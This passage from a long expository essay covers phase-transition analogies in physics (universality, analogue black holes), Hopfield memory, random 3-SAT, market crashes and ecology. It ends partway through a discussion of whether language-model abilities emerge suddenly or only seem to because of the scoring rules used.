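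| Exponent | Landau's theory | Modern theory | Measured in fluids | Measured in magnets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β | 0.5 | 0.3265 | 0.324 to 0.341 | 0.315 to 0.34 |
| γ | 1 | 1.237 | 1.14 to 1.23 | 1.14 to 1.25 |
| ν | 0.5 | 0.630 | 0.62 | 0.64 |

*Ising Universality in Three Dimensions* lists a measured β of 0.326 ± 0.003 for a single substance, hydrogen. The fluid value of 0.341 ± 0.002 agrees less well with theory. At face value, it differs from the theoretical value by seven times its stated error. The exponents hold only in the limit as t approaches 1, however, and fitting over too wide a range of temperatures can bias the result. Still, the values for fluids and magnets are much closer to each other than either is to Landau's 0.5. *Conformal bootstrap* (2025), a more recent review, gives an experimental ν of 0.63 ± 0.01.

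### Coarse-graining step by step

The explanation came in the early 1970s with Kenneth Wilson's renormalisation group, which blurs out a system's small-scale detail one step at a time.

The simplest example is a single row of spins. Let K be the pull between neighbours divided by the temperature, so that a cold magnet has a large K. Two spins that pull on each other directly are e^(2K) times as likely to agree as to disagree. Now take two spins that are connected only through a third one between them, and ignore the direction of the middle one by adding up both possibilities. If the outer spins agree, the total weight is e^(2K) + e^(−2K). If they disagree, their pulls on the middle spin cancel and the total is 2. The outer spins are therefore cosh(2K) times as likely to agree as to disagree, exactly as if the middle spin were gone and they pulled on each other with a strength K′, where

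K′ = ½ ln cosh(2K)

Removing every second spin in this way leaves a row with half as many spins and a new strength. One then shrinks the picture to restore the original spacing and repeats the procedure. Starting from K = 1, the strength falls to 0.66, 0.35, 0.11 and towards zero. From far enough away, the row looks like a very hot magnet whatever its actual temperature, so a single row of spins has no phase transition above absolute zero.

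In a flat sheet, spins also have neighbours in a second direction. A rough approximation by Alexander Migdal and Leo Kadanoff accounts for this by doubling the pull before removing any spins, which gives K′ = ½ ln cosh(4K). The outcome now depends on the starting strength. From 0.30, the strength goes to 0.297, 0.292, 0.283 and eventually to zero, while from 0.31 it goes to 0.314, 0.320, 0.330 and grows without limit. At about 0.305, it doesn't change. This fixed point is the critical point, where the magnet looks the same at every scale.

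The exponents come from how quickly a magnet moves away from the fixed point as the scale increases. In three dimensions, accurate calculations show that each doubling of the scale makes the magnet look about three times as far from its critical temperature. The same step halves the correlation distance, counted in spins. So a magnet three times closer to the critical temperature has correlations that reach twice as far, and ν is about ln 2/ln 3, or 0.63.

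Real materials have other features, such as the shape of the crystal and weaker interactions between distant spins. Near the fixed point, each step multiplies the effect of these features by a factor smaller than one, so the effect fades. Materials that differ only in these features therefore end up at the same fixed point and have the same exponents. Physicists call this universality and say that the materials belong to the same universality class.

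The number of dimensions, the symmetry of the order parameter and the range of the forces are usually enough to determine the class. In a flat sheet, β is exactly 1/8. The order parameter in a uniaxial magnet is a single number that can be positive or negative, while in superfluid helium it behaves like an arrow that can point anywhere in a plane. This difference in symmetry gives the two systems different exponents. If every spin pulls equally on every other, β goes back to 0.5.

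It can still be hard to tell which class a system belongs to. Electric forces have a long range, so some physicists expected certain fluids made of charged particles to have Landau's exponents. Pelissetto and Vicari report a consensus that these fluids behave like other fluids, but sometimes only extremely close to the critical point. Further away, measurements look like what Landau's theory predicts.

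A simple model shows how a fluid can be in the same class as a magnet. It divides space into small cells, each either holding a molecule or empty. If "up" stands for full and "down" for empty, the formula for the energy becomes that of a magnet. The model is crude, but the details it gets wrong are the sort that fade near the critical point. A real fluid also lacks one of the magnet's symmetries. Turning every spin upside down gives an equally good magnet, but a fluid behaves differently if its full and empty cells are swapped. Hesse's table would list this difference under the negative analogy, and nobody could tell by looking at it whether it was a critical difference. The renormalisation group shows that it is not, because the asymmetry only adds corrections that vanish at the critical point.

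Universality covers only some properties. Hydrogen's critical temperature is −240 °C and water's is 374 °C, and no measurement on one substance would reveal the other's.

None of this is a mathematical proof. *Region bounds, error margins and certified positivity in the numerical conformal bootstrap* (Reehorst, 2026) gives the first rigorous bounds on the exponents, placing ν between 0.565 and 0.690 for any theory that meets a short list of assumptions. Reehorst adds that the belief in a single fixed point for fluids and magnets still rests on renormalisation arguments. Those arguments are convincing largely because physicists have been able to measure both kinds of system. Someone who had measured β only in a magnet could have correctly predicted its value for hydrogen.

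### Sound in place of light

In the mid-1970s Stephen Hawking calculated that black holes give off faint thermal radiation. Nobody has detected it, because for black holes of the size astronomers observe, it would be millions of times colder than the microwave background that fills space. The calculation is also open to doubt, because tracing the radiation back towards the horizon, the boundary from within which light cannot escape, gives wavelengths so short that the theories Hawking used probably no longer apply.

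In 1981 William Unruh showed that sound in a moving fluid can obey equations of the same form as those for waves near a black hole. Where the fluid flows inwards faster than sound travels, no sound can get out. Physicists call such a system a dumb hole, meaning a mute one. By Hawking's reasoning, it should give off faint sound. Unruh's calculation has a weak point similar to the one in Hawking's, because it treats the fluid as continuous even though the sound waves, traced back in time, become shorter than the distance between atoms. But experimenters can test the prediction in a real fluid. Several groups have reported related effects in water tanks, and in 2016 Jeff Steinhauer reported signs of the quantum version in a cloud of atoms so cold that they share a single quantum state.

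*Confirmation via Analogue Simulation* (Dardashti, Thébault and Winsberg, 2014) argues that experiments like these could confirm that real black holes radiate. The argument assumes that one model describes the fluid adequately for the purpose, that another does the same for the black hole, and that the two models share a mathematical form. Experimenters can then observe the effect in the fluid and infer that it also occurs in the black hole.

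Matching equations are not enough for this, so they add an argument that the short wavelengths make no difference, which they call a universality argument by comparison with fluids and magnets. The theoretical part is a 2005 calculation by Unruh and Ralf Schützhold, which found that, under certain conditions, a wide range of possible short-wavelength effects would leave the radiation almost unchanged. The rest would come from experiments that find the effect in several very different media.

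### A worked example

The three then worked with the philosopher Stephan Hartmann to put the argument in terms of probability. *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments* (Dardashti, Hartmann and colleagues, 2016) introduces an assumption X, that physics at very short wavelengths has no significant effect on the radiation. X applies to both black holes and fluids. A successful experiment on a fluid makes X more probable, which in turn makes the black-hole model more probable. The paper proves that the experiment confirms the black-hole model as long as X is neither certain nor impossible and each of these links is positive. The problem of old evidence doesn't arise, because the experiment gives new evidence.

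Here is a simplified version with invented numbers. Suppose that X has a probability of 0.5, and that the model of each system is right with probability 0.9 if X holds and 0.3 if it doesn't. Before any experiment, the model of the target is right with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60. Now suppose we learn that the model of one source is right. This is three times as likely if X holds as if it doesn't, so the odds on X go from 1:1 to 3:1 and its probability rises to 0.75. The probability that the target's model is right then rises to 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75. Each further source whose model turns out to be right triples the odds on X again.

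| Sources whose models are right | Probability of X | Probability that the target's model is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.89 |

However many source experiments succeed, the probability that the target's model is right can't exceed 0.90, because even if X is certain, that model has a one-in-ten chance of being wrong for other reasons. Dardashti and colleagues derive a general formula for this ceiling, and in the cases they plot with X more likely than not, three or four successful experiments nearly reach it. If the first source's model had instead turned out to be wrong, the probability of X would have dropped to 0.125 and the target's to about 0.38. *Analogue Quantum Simulation* (2023), a later defence of the approach by Hangleiter, Carolan and Thébault, accepts that future experiments on other platforms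 may fail.

If the two systems share no assumption like X, the probability of the claim about the target system stays at 0.60 whatever the laboratory results, even if the equations match perfectly. It also stays at 0.60 if everyone is already certain of X, because there is nothing left to learn about X.

We also learn less about the target from sources whose basic physics is better known. Dardashti and colleagues therefore expect to learn more from a successful experiment on superfluid helium-3 than from one on the cold atom clouds, which physicists understand better. Suppose a source is so well understood that its model would be right with probability 0.9 if X holds and 0.85 if it doesn't. Success was likely either way, so it raises the probability of the claim about the target only from 0.60 to 0.61.

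However, this isn't true of every kind of extra knowledge. If the two probabilities are 0.99 and 0.3 instead of 0.9 and 0.3, the source is better known, yet its success raises the target's probability to 0.76 rather than 0.75. The size of the increase depends on how much more likely the success is with X than without it.

### Does the argument assume its conclusion?

Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich (2019), in *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments*, object that the original argument begs the question. It assumes that Hawking's model describes black holes adequately, which is what physicists want to find out. They argue that the experiments show only that anything that fits the model will radiate, not that actual black holes fit it.

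They distinguish cases by whether anybody can examine the target system. The same equation describes resonance in a pendulum and in an electrical circuit, and physicists can use one to learn about the other because they can check that each obeys the equation. Nobody can check this for a black hole. Ordinary experiments even make one condition in Unruh and Schützhold's calculation, a preferred frame of reference at the smallest scales, look unlikely.

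The probability model assumes less, since it needs only a chance that X bears on black holes. Crowther and colleagues reply that the link between X and the target is still an assumption, and that with it people could grow increasingly confident about black holes "without ever looking at a black hole". They compare this to a dispute about consciousness. One philosopher thinks that any system with the right functional organisation is conscious, even the whole population of China if it were organised like a brain. Another thinks this is almost certainly false. Observing thousands of conscious humans should not gradually convert the second philosopher, because the observations don't bear on the point in dispute.

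In the worked example, the dispute is about the gap between 0.9 and 0.3 for the target. If the black-hole model had a probability of 0.6 whether or not X held, it would stay at 0.6 after any number of experiments on fluids. The critics are right that no such experiment can measure that gap. But one can assume a gap without assuming that black holes radiate, so the charge of circularity seems too strong against the later version. The support is still only as good as the independent reasons for believing in the gap, and this is the later version's main weakness.

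Nappo and Cangiotti (2025), in *What's so special about black hole simulations?*, reject both positions. Against the defenders, they point out that Unruh and Schützhold's result applies to black holes only if its conditions hold there, and nobody has independent evidence that they do. Without such evidence, finding the effect in one medium after another only adds to the number of instances, which is weak support for a claim about a target known to be different. Biologists have stronger grounds for generalising from one animal to others, because they can appeal to common ancestry.

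One reply to the sceptics is that their objection would rule out too much. Galileo's argument for mountains on the moon relied on light travelling in straight lines there, which nobody had confirmed. Astronomers also draw conclusions about distant stars from nearer ones without being able to visit either.

Their own account goes back to Hesse. Dumb holes and black holes both have a horizon that waves cannot cross from the inside and a maximum wave speed, and the usual equations for both probably fail at very short wavelengths. Physicists can recognise these similarities without first accepting Hawking's model. The list is partly an answer to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which had found no base of known similarities in this case. In the fluid, the equations are known to fail at the scale of atoms. If the sound counterpart of Hawking radiation appears anyway, that failure doesn't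 prevent it, which is some reason to think a similar failure wouldn't prevent the radiation from a black hole.

Nappo and Cangiotti claim only limited support, less than a drug trial on mice gives for humans. Even this depends on there being no known critical difference between the two systems, which is easy to satisfy when little is known about the target. Their probability model also assumes that the effect is insensitive to the physical details across a range that includes both systems. So they agree with the defenders that something must connect source and target, but disagree about what justifies believing in that connection.

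Their practical advice, though, is to make the source's conditions as close as possible to the target's. They would not look for poorly understood media, because experimenters need to know a medium well to be sure they have seen the effect.

### Small models as stand-ins for large ones

AI researchers make such inferences all the time. They study small networks because large ones are expensive to train and hard to analyse, and they test present models partly to learn about future ones. The philosophers were arguing about black holes, but their probability model applies to AI without changes. The small network is the source, the large one is the target, and X is whatever would make the two behave alike in the relevant respect.

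X has to be stated for a particular claim. If someone takes the jump in Lavie and colleagues' one-layer network as evidence that a large language model will suddenly acquire some ability, X would be something like "networks with standard attention learn such tasks by switching between two competing solutions, whatever their size". To have good reason to believe this, we would need to know that the large model also has two competing solutions for the task, that its many other layers don't smooth out the switch, and that training finds the better solution, none of which a calculation about one layer can establish.

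For fluids and magnets, the renormalisation group gives a short list of facts that determine whether a result from one system applies to another. Neural networks have no accepted list of this kind. Lavie and colleagues' results suggest that it would have to include the type of attention, and it might include other things that now look like engineering details. Even a complete list might cover only some properties. For example, the number of training examples at which their network switched may be more like a critical temperature, which differs from one substance to the next, than like an exponent.

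Scaling laws come closer to resting on a tested assumption, which is that small and large training runs follow the same power law. Researchers can check this by fitting the law to small runs, training a larger model, and comparing its loss with the prediction. But the laws have no accepted explanation, so the main reason to trust the next extrapolation is that earlier ones succeeded. Nappo and Cangiotti consider this kind of counting of instances weak.

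AI is a more favourable case than black holes in two respects. First, researchers can test directly whether a result from a small network holds in large models that already exist, which is ordinary experimentation by the standard of Crowther and colleagues. They can't examine a future model until somebody trains it, but each new model lets them check expectations based on earlier ones. Second, engineers reuse designs, so successive models often share an architecture and much of their training procedure. Like the common ancestry of mice and humans, this gives some reason to expect results to carry over, though a weaker reason when developers change the data or the training method along with the size.

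Running many small experiments may help less than the table suggests, because the calculation treats the sources as independent once X is given. Five small networks that share the same code and training data could all owe their result to the same quirk. If the second network was bound to do whatever the first one did, its success adds nothing, and the target stays at 0.75 instead of rising to 0.84. For similar reasons, we learn little about X by running a network so simple that its behavior has already been calculated. It would be more informative to use the theory of the simple network to predict something unexpected about a larger one, and then measure it.

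Claims about abrupt change raise a special difficulty because the disagreement is about whether size matters. Suppose a hundred small models lack some dangerous ability, and a developer concludes that a model a hundred times larger will lack it too. The developer is assuming that nothing relevant changes between the two sizes, which is what someone who expects a threshold denies. Testing more small models of the same size would not settle the disagreement. Testing models of increasing sizes could settle it up to the largest size tested. Beyond that, the developer would need a reason, such as a theory of how the ability arises, to think that the threshold isn't at a slightly larger size.

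## How have phase-transition analogies fared in other fields?

Researchers have applied the idea of a phase transition to memory, logic puzzles, computing, finance and ecology. Some of these attempts are decades old, which is long enough to judge their results. The analogy has worked best where the new system is defined so that it obeys the same equations as the physical one, as a computer program can be. Results have been mixed where researchers only assumed that the equations applied.

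### A memory made of spins

John Hopfield's memory network derives from a model of a spin glass, an unusual kind of magnet. In iron, all the spins tend to align, but in a spin glass some pairs tend to align and others tend to point in opposite directions. Quanta Magazine's *The Strange Physics That Gave Birth to AI* (2025) recounts how David Sherrington and Scott Kirkpatrick modelled such a material in 1975 by letting every spin interact with every other at a random strength. The energy of their model forms a rugged landscape with many valleys. In 1982 Hopfield chose the interactions so that the valleys represented memories. A network that starts from a damaged version of a memory then moves downhill to the complete one.

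Each of the network's N neurons has the value +1 or −1. The network stores a pattern by strengthening the connections between neurons that have the same value in it and weakening the connections between those that differ. To recall a pattern, each neuron adds up its inputs from the others and takes the sign of the total. If the network is already in a stored pattern, that pattern pushes each neuron towards its correct value with a strength of 1. The other stored patterns add random noise, with a typical strength of √(P/N) for P patterns. With 100 patterns and 1,000 neurons, the noise is about 0.32 and flips fewer than one neuron in a thousand. With 200 patterns, it flips about 13.

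Nothing in this estimate suggests a sudden failure. That comes from feedback, because each wrong neuron adds to the noise that the others receive. Daniel Amit, Hanoch Gutfreund and Haim Sompolinsky worked out the final result in 1985 with methods from spin-glass theory. Write α for the number of patterns per neuron and m for the overlap between the network's final state and the stored pattern, so that m = 1 means perfect recall. Without random noise in the neurons themselves, their solution for a very large network reduces to

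x√(2α) = erf(x) − (2x/√π)e^(−x²), with m = erf(x)

where erf is another S-shaped curve. As with the iron magnet, one looks for the points where a straight line (the left-hand side) meets a curve (the right-hand side). In the magnet, the crossing slides down to zero as the temperature rises. Here the curve starts out flatter than the line, rises above it and then flattens again, so as α increases the line loses contact with the curve all at once, at a high value of m. At α = 0.10, about one neuron in a thousand ends up wrong. At α = 0.138, it is about 16 in a thousand, and just beyond that no solution with recall exists. The textbook *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) gives the example of a network with 1,000 neurons that reliably recalls 137 patterns but produces nothing meaningful if one or two more are added. In a network of that size the change would really be somewhat blurred.

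Later calculations moved the limit only slightly. *Techniques of replica symmetry breaking and the storage problem* reports a value of 0.144 and then, after several cross-checks, 0.1382. The limit depends more on the assumptions. *Dynamic Capacity Estimation in Hopfield Networks* (2017) notes that 0.138 applies to independent random patterns when a few errors are allowed. If recall must be perfect, capacity is proportional to N/log N, so the number of patterns per neuron shrinks as the network grows.

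Philosophers have usually studied analogies separately from templates, meaning equations and methods that researchers reuse across fields. *Magnetized memories*, by Knuuttila and Loettgers, traces how a theory of magnets came to be applied to memory, and argues from that history that an account of such transfers needs both analogies and templates. It proposes a "model template", which combines a piece of mathematics with a general idea of the kind of system it fits. For spins, the idea is that many simple units with two states each can behave collectively in ways that no single unit does. This idea gave Hopfield a reason to try the mathematics on neurons, and the mathematics then gave a storage limit of 0.138 patterns per neuron.

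A physical analogy's success with one system doesn't show that it fits another. Real neurons don't have the symmetric connections that Hopfield assumed, and Neuronal Dynamics' *Memory and Attractor Dynamics* reports that without them the energy landscape is lost. More realistic models still have attractors, which are states that the activity settles towards, but it is unclear whether the activity that researchers record in the cortex during memory tasks has anything to do with them.

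### Random logic puzzles

Solving a 3-SAT puzzle means setting each variable in a list to true or false so that every clause in a second list is satisfied. A clause might be "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and it fails only if all three parts fail. If the clauses are generated at random, nearly every large puzzle has a solution when there are few clauses per variable, and almost none does when there are many.

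Counting solutions gives an upper limit on the ratio of clauses to variables at which most puzzles stop having any. Each clause rules out an eighth of all assignments, so with n variables and m clauses the average number of solutions is 2ⁿ(7/8)ᵐ. This average shrinks toward zero as n grows if m/n is above ln 2/ln(8/7), or about 5.19. The actual change happens at a lower ratio, because a few puzzles with very many solutions keep the average up when most puzzles already have none.

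A physicist can treat the variables as spins and the number of violated clauses as the energy, so that a puzzle has a solution if its lowest energy is zero. This only restates the puzzle, but solving it took less certain steps. In the cavity method, physicists imagine adding a spin to a very large disordered system and look for statistics that stay the same. The results suggested that the solutions fall into separate clusters near the transition. Mertens, Mézard and Zecchina estimated how many clusters survive as clauses are added, and put the threshold at about 4.267 clauses per variable in *Threshold Values of Random K-SAT from the Cavity Method*.

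Physicists themselves had doubts about the approximation. In *Instability of one-step replica-symmetry-broken phase in satisfiability problems*, Montanari, Parisi and Ricci-Tersenghi found that it breaks down below about 4.15 clauses per variable but seems to be right at the transition. In *Revisiting the cavity-method threshold for random 3-SAT*, Lundow and Markström (2017) used detailed simulations to question the predicted value.

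A partial proof came only in 1999, when Ehud Friedgut showed that the range of m/n over which puzzles go from almost certainly solvable to almost certainly unsolvable keeps narrowing as the puzzles grow. His result did not rule out that the range also keeps moving. The threshold at which a random network becomes connected does move with the network's size, as Cheeseman, Kanefsky and Taylor noted in 1991. It takes an average of about 7 links per point to connect a thousand points and about 14 to connect a million. So evidence that a change gets sharper with size is not enough on its own to predict where the change will happen in a larger system.

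Jian Ding, Allan Sly and Nike Sun proved in *Proof of the satisfiability conjecture for large k* (2014) that puzzles with k variables per clause have a fixed threshold, exactly where the physicists had predicted, provided k is large enough. Their estimates for one half of the proof need k to be at least 3,269, so the proof does not cover puzzles with three variables per clause.

In 2026, mathematicians and AI settled much of the rest. Carenini proved that a fixed threshold exists for every clause length of three or more. An internal OpenAI model found another proof, which Gamarnik rewrote for human readers in *The satisfiability conjecture for random k-SAT formulas* (2026). In October, *An upper bound of 4.268 for the random 3-SAT satisfiability threshold* (Vorobyev, 2026) lowered the best upper limit from 4.4898 to 4.268. A month later, *The random k-SAT threshold is at most the survey propagation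 prediction* (Achlioptas and Vorobyev, 2026) lowered it to the physicists' value, 4.26678. The threshold could still lie below that value, and *The satisfiability threshold for random K-SAT and the zero-temperature Mézard-Parisi formula* (Panchenko, 2026) lists exact equality as an open problem. The lower limit Vorobyev gives, which comes from analysing algorithms that find solutions, is only 3.52.

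Panchenko also shows that the same transition can look abrupt or continuous, depending on the choice of order parameter. In the limit of large puzzles, the probability that a puzzle has a solution jumps from 1 to 0 at the threshold, while the smallest possible number of violated clauses, divided by the number of variables, rises from zero without a jump.

The methods behind the 3-SAT prediction have a good record elsewhere. Suppose N workers must each take one of N jobs, and the cost of each pairing is drawn at random from an exponential distribution with mean 1. Zecchina and Perrupato (2026), in *From Spin Glass Theory to Optimization in High Dimensions*, describe how Marc Mézard and Giorgio Parisi used spin-glass theory to predict that the average cost of the cheapest complete assignment approaches π²/6 as N grows. David Aldous proved this in 2001. In 1998 Parisi conjectured an exact formula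 for any N, 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/N², which two groups independently proved in 2004. Yet Gamarnik stresses that the physicists' method is still a heuristic without a rigorous justification.

Mathematicians had to confirm the physicists' results case by case, which they could do because the problems were completely specified. The energy that the physicists assigned to a 3-SAT puzzle, for example, was not in doubt, so a failed prediction would have meant a mistake in the calculation. A failed prediction about a brain or a market could also mean that the model doesn't describe that system.

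### A forecast about AI from 1987

In 1987 Bernardo Huberman and Tad Hogg predicted that large AI systems would change suddenly from disconnected parts into coherent wholes as their connectivity passed a critical value. They meant the AI of their time, such as networks of linked concepts and programs that search through possibilities.

*Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence* (Luu, 2017) describes a model in which one process sets off others, which set off more. The branching ratio z is the average number that each process sets off. The first process leads on average to z others, then z², then z³, so when z is below 1 the average total, including the first, is 1/(1 − z). That is 2 processes at z = 0.5, 10 at z = 0.9 and 100 at z = 0.99. At z = 1 the average total is infinite unless something limits the number of generations, as it does in any real system. The table gives the average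 total for two such limits.

| z | 10 generations | 100 generations | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | infinite |
| 1.1 | 16 | 138,000 | infinite |

The total rises gently through z = 1 with 10 generations and steeply with 100, which is the sharpening with size that physicists look for.

The model fits search well. Suppose a program has ten options at every step, only one of them correct, and a rule of thumb that fails to eliminate any given wrong option with probability p. The branching ratio is then 10p. By the formula Luu gives, the program examines about 1.5 positions for each step of a long solution if p is 0.05, about 5 if p is 0.09 and about 46 if p is 0.099. Once p reaches 0.1, the number per step grows without limit as solutions get longer, so a slightly worse rule of thumb can make an easy search impractical.

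Huberman, Hogg and Jeff Shrager also studied networks in which activity spreads between linked concepts and fades with time. If the links are random, activity can spread across the whole network only when each node has more than about one link on average. In simulations with 100 nodes, the change appeared near the predicted point, although the small network made it more gradual, and fluctuations grew around it. Luu finds the result unsurprising because the models closely resemble random graphs and spin systems that physicists already knew to have transitions. *Phase Transitions in Neural Networks* (Chover, 1987) shows that infinite models of patches of cortex must have phase transitions, but finite versions may have none in the classical sense. The finite versions can still show distinct changes in their temporary behaviour.

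Today's networks mostly don't meet the assumptions behind the prediction about connectivity. That prediction concerns sparse random links, with a threshold at about one link per node. In a typical layer of a language model, every unit receives input from all the units in the previous layer, often thousands of them. Even models far too small to do anything interesting are fully connected in this way, so they are already well above the threshold, and larger models are further above it. The links aren't random either, since training sets their strengths, and some of them suppress activity instead of passing it on. Activity can still grow or die out from layer to layer, but that depends on the strengths of the links, and designers choose the starting strengths and rescale the signals to prevent it.

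Connectivity was a real control parameter in the systems that Huberman and Hogg analysed, but AI developers went on to build a different kind of system. Huberman and Hogg's arithmetic would apply more directly to AI agents that hand each other tasks, if somebody measured how many new tasks each task creates.

### Market crashes as critical points

The physicist Didier Sornette has argued since the 1990s that stock-market crashes resemble critical points. In the best-known version, which he published with Anders Johansen and Olivier Ledoit in 2000, traders are like spins. Each one buys or sells, partly by imitating a few others. As imitation strengthens, larger and larger groups act alike, until a small disturbance can make many traders sell at once. The risk of a crash grows as a power law of the time remaining before a critical date. Traders who know the risk will hold shares only if the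 price rises fast enough to make up for it, so the price accelerates. If τ is the time remaining, the model gives

ln(price) = A − Bτ^q [1 + C cos(ω ln τ + φ)]

with q between 0 and 1. The cosine adds oscillations that speed up by a constant ratio. If the ratio is 2, there might be peaks 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 months before the critical date.

The curve has seven parameters to fit (A, B, C, q, ω, φ and the critical date), so it can match many price histories that have nothing to do with imitation. A missed date isn't clear evidence against the model either, because the critical date is only the most likely time for a crash, and a bubble can end without one.

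The forecasting record is uneven. In July 2009 Sornette's group announced that a bubble in Chinese shares was likely to end later that month, and the Shanghai market began a sharp fall in early August. But in 2002 Sornette and Wei-Xing Zhou had used a related formula to forecast a severe fall in American shares from early 2003 into the first half of 2004, when shares in fact rose strongly. David Brée and Nathan Lael Joseph later examined eleven crashes in the Hong Kong market between 1970 and 2008, and only seven gave fitted values in the range that Johansen and Sornette had described as typical. Sornette's group responded to the worry about selective reporting by sealing some of its forecasts and revealing them months later. This makes failures harder to hide, although people still have to agree on what counts as the end of a bubble.

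In *Market Crashes as Critical Phenomena?*, Jennifer Jhun, Patricia Palacios and James Weatherall (2018) consider what the model would explain if it were right. They read it as a minimal model, meaning one that explains a pattern without representing most of the details of any actual market. Such explanations often don't mention causes, but the three argue that this one does. If imitation drives the risk, getting traders to imitate each other less would make a crash less likely.

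Their analysis shows how the analogy would be useful, but it can't provide the missing evidence that markets work this way. Physicists can calculate from the known interactions in a magnet which details become unimportant near the critical point. No one has a comparable calculation based on how traders actually influence each other. The power law and the oscillations follow from the assumed network of imitation, and the price data are only a weak test of them.

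### Slowing recovery in ecosystems

Some ecosystems change abruptly. A clear lake that receives more and more fertiliser from nearby farms can stay clear for years and then turn murky within a season or two. Ecologists have looked for warning signs in how such systems recover from small disturbances. Suppose a lake keeps a fraction a of each disturbance from one week to the next, and every week brings a new random shock:

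next deviation = a × present deviation + new shock

If the shocks have a variance of 1 and the deviations have settled to a steady variance V, then V = a²V + 1, so V = 1/(1 − a²). V is 1.3 at a = 0.5, 5.3 at a = 0.9 and 50 at a = 0.99. Recovery also slows as a rises. A disturbance halves in one week at a = 0.5, about seven weeks at a = 0.9 and about 69 weeks at a = 0.99. An ecologist measuring the lake weekly would see larger swings, and each measurement would look more like the one before.

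In lakes and other systems, when gradually changing conditions make a resting state less stable, the pull back towards it weakens and a approaches 1. Something similar happens in the magnet, where each round of feeding m back into its equation multiplies a small m by about 1/t, which approaches 1 at the critical temperature. The same fact about stability covers both systems, as Norton would want, and it applies to a single lake without assuming an infinitely large one. But someone still has to show that a particular ecosystem is losing stability in this way. A storm can push a lake into its murky state without warning while a is still 0.5. The variance can also rise without any loss of stability, since doubling the size of the shocks quadruples it even if a stays the same.

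Stephen Carpenter and colleagues tested the idea on a whole lake in Michigan, in a study published in 2011. Over three years they gradually added predatory bass to the lake, which was full of smaller fish. Warning signals appeared more than a year before the food web had finished changing. They also monitored a neighbouring lake that they left alone, so they could tell these signals from the effects of the weather both lakes shared.

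Most other evidence comes from historical records of systems that collapsed. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012), Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings object to relying on such records. They simulated systems that never lost stability but sometimes collapsed by chance. When they selected only the runs that had collapsed, the usual statistics signalled an approaching transition too often. A stable system collapses by chance when several shocks push it in the same direction, and this looks like slow recovery. They point out that experiments with replicates avoid the problem.

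The fallacy in their title is to confuse how often collapsing systems give a signal with how often a signal is followed by collapse. Imagine 1,000 lakes, of which 20 are about to collapse, and suppose the signal appears in 80% of those and in 10% of the others. Someone who studies only the 20 will find the signal in 16 of them and think it reliable. But it also appears in 98 healthy lakes, so a lake that shows it has only a 14% chance of collapsing. AI researchers could make the same mistake by searching only the records of networks that learned something suddenly and finding unusual fluctuations beforehand. They would also need to know how often such fluctuations occur in networks that had no such jump.

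## Do abilities appear suddenly as language models grow?

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues cited Huberman and Hogg's 1987 forecast when they described emergent abilities, which larger models have and smaller ones lack, as a phase transition. On their graphs, performance stays near random guessing over a wide range of model sizes and then climbs well above it. They argued that nobody could have predicted the climb by extending the flat part of the curve.

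The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) repeats the figures for the best-known case, three-digit addition. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

The size at which an ability appeared varied between model families. On a simple arithmetic benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-3 rose above chance at 13 billion parameters and Google's LaMDA only at 68 billion. On exam questions from dozens of subjects, DeepMind's Gopher needed 280 billion parameters but its Chinchilla only 70 billion. Chinchilla took about as much computing power to train as Gopher because it was trained on more text. Model size therefore can't be the only control parameter, and Wei and colleagues themselves warned that the threshold is not a fixed property of the ability.

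The Word in Context test provides a good example of a failed prediction. In it, a model has to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance at any size when given one example, and its developers suggested that its design might be at fault. Google's PaLM later did better than chance at 540 billion parameters, without the design changes they had proposed.

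### How a smooth gain can look like a jump

The three addition scores come from three separate models, and the largest is thirteen times the size of the next, so the scores can't show what happens at sizes in between. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) raised the more basic objection that the jump may come from the scoring rule.

Suppose an answer has five symbols and scores a point only if all five are right. If each symbol is right with probability p, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability p⁵. The table compares this scoring rule with one that counts wrong symbols.

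| Chance that each symbol is right | Chance that all five are right | Average number of wrong symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.002 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.17 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.5 |

The first and last columns change by equal steps, but the middle column, for the same models, stays close to zero and then rises sharply.

The same arithmetic can be applied in reverse to the addition scores. If each answer has three digits, success rates of 1%, 8% and 80% on whole answers correspond to 22%, 43% and 93% on single digits. Single-digit accuracy rose by about 19 percentage points per doubling of model size up to 13 billion parameters and by about 13 points per doubling after that, so progress on this measure was a little slower during the jump than before it.

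A small test makes the flat part of the curve look even flatter. A model that gets one sum in a thousand right will score zero on a test of 100 sums about nine times out of ten. Multiple-choice tests can make gradual improvement look sudden. If a model always picks the option to which it assigns the highest probability, then on a question with two options it will stay wrong as its probability for the right one rises from 0.1 to 0.49, and become right when that probability reaches 0.51.

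Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on four sizes of GPT-3, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they rescored the same outputs by the number of symbols that needed correcting, the improvement became gradual. When they used more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, they found that two all-or-nothing scoring rules accounted for more than 92% of the emergent abilities people had identified, though this would be weaker evidence if most tasks used those rules anyway. They also produced artificial jumps. For example, an image classifier whose accuracy rose smoothly with size seemed to acquire an ability suddenly when they gave it credit only for getting several images in a row right.

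Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss improved with size even among small models whose scores stayed near chance. But they thought the scoring rule was only a partial explanation, because no one could use it to predict the size at which the scores would start to rise.

The mathematics in the 2023 paper helps to show what is left to explain. Write N for the number of parameters and L for the length of the answer, and suppose that the loss on each symbol follows a power law, (c/N)^a, where c and a are constants. The probability of a fully correct answer is then

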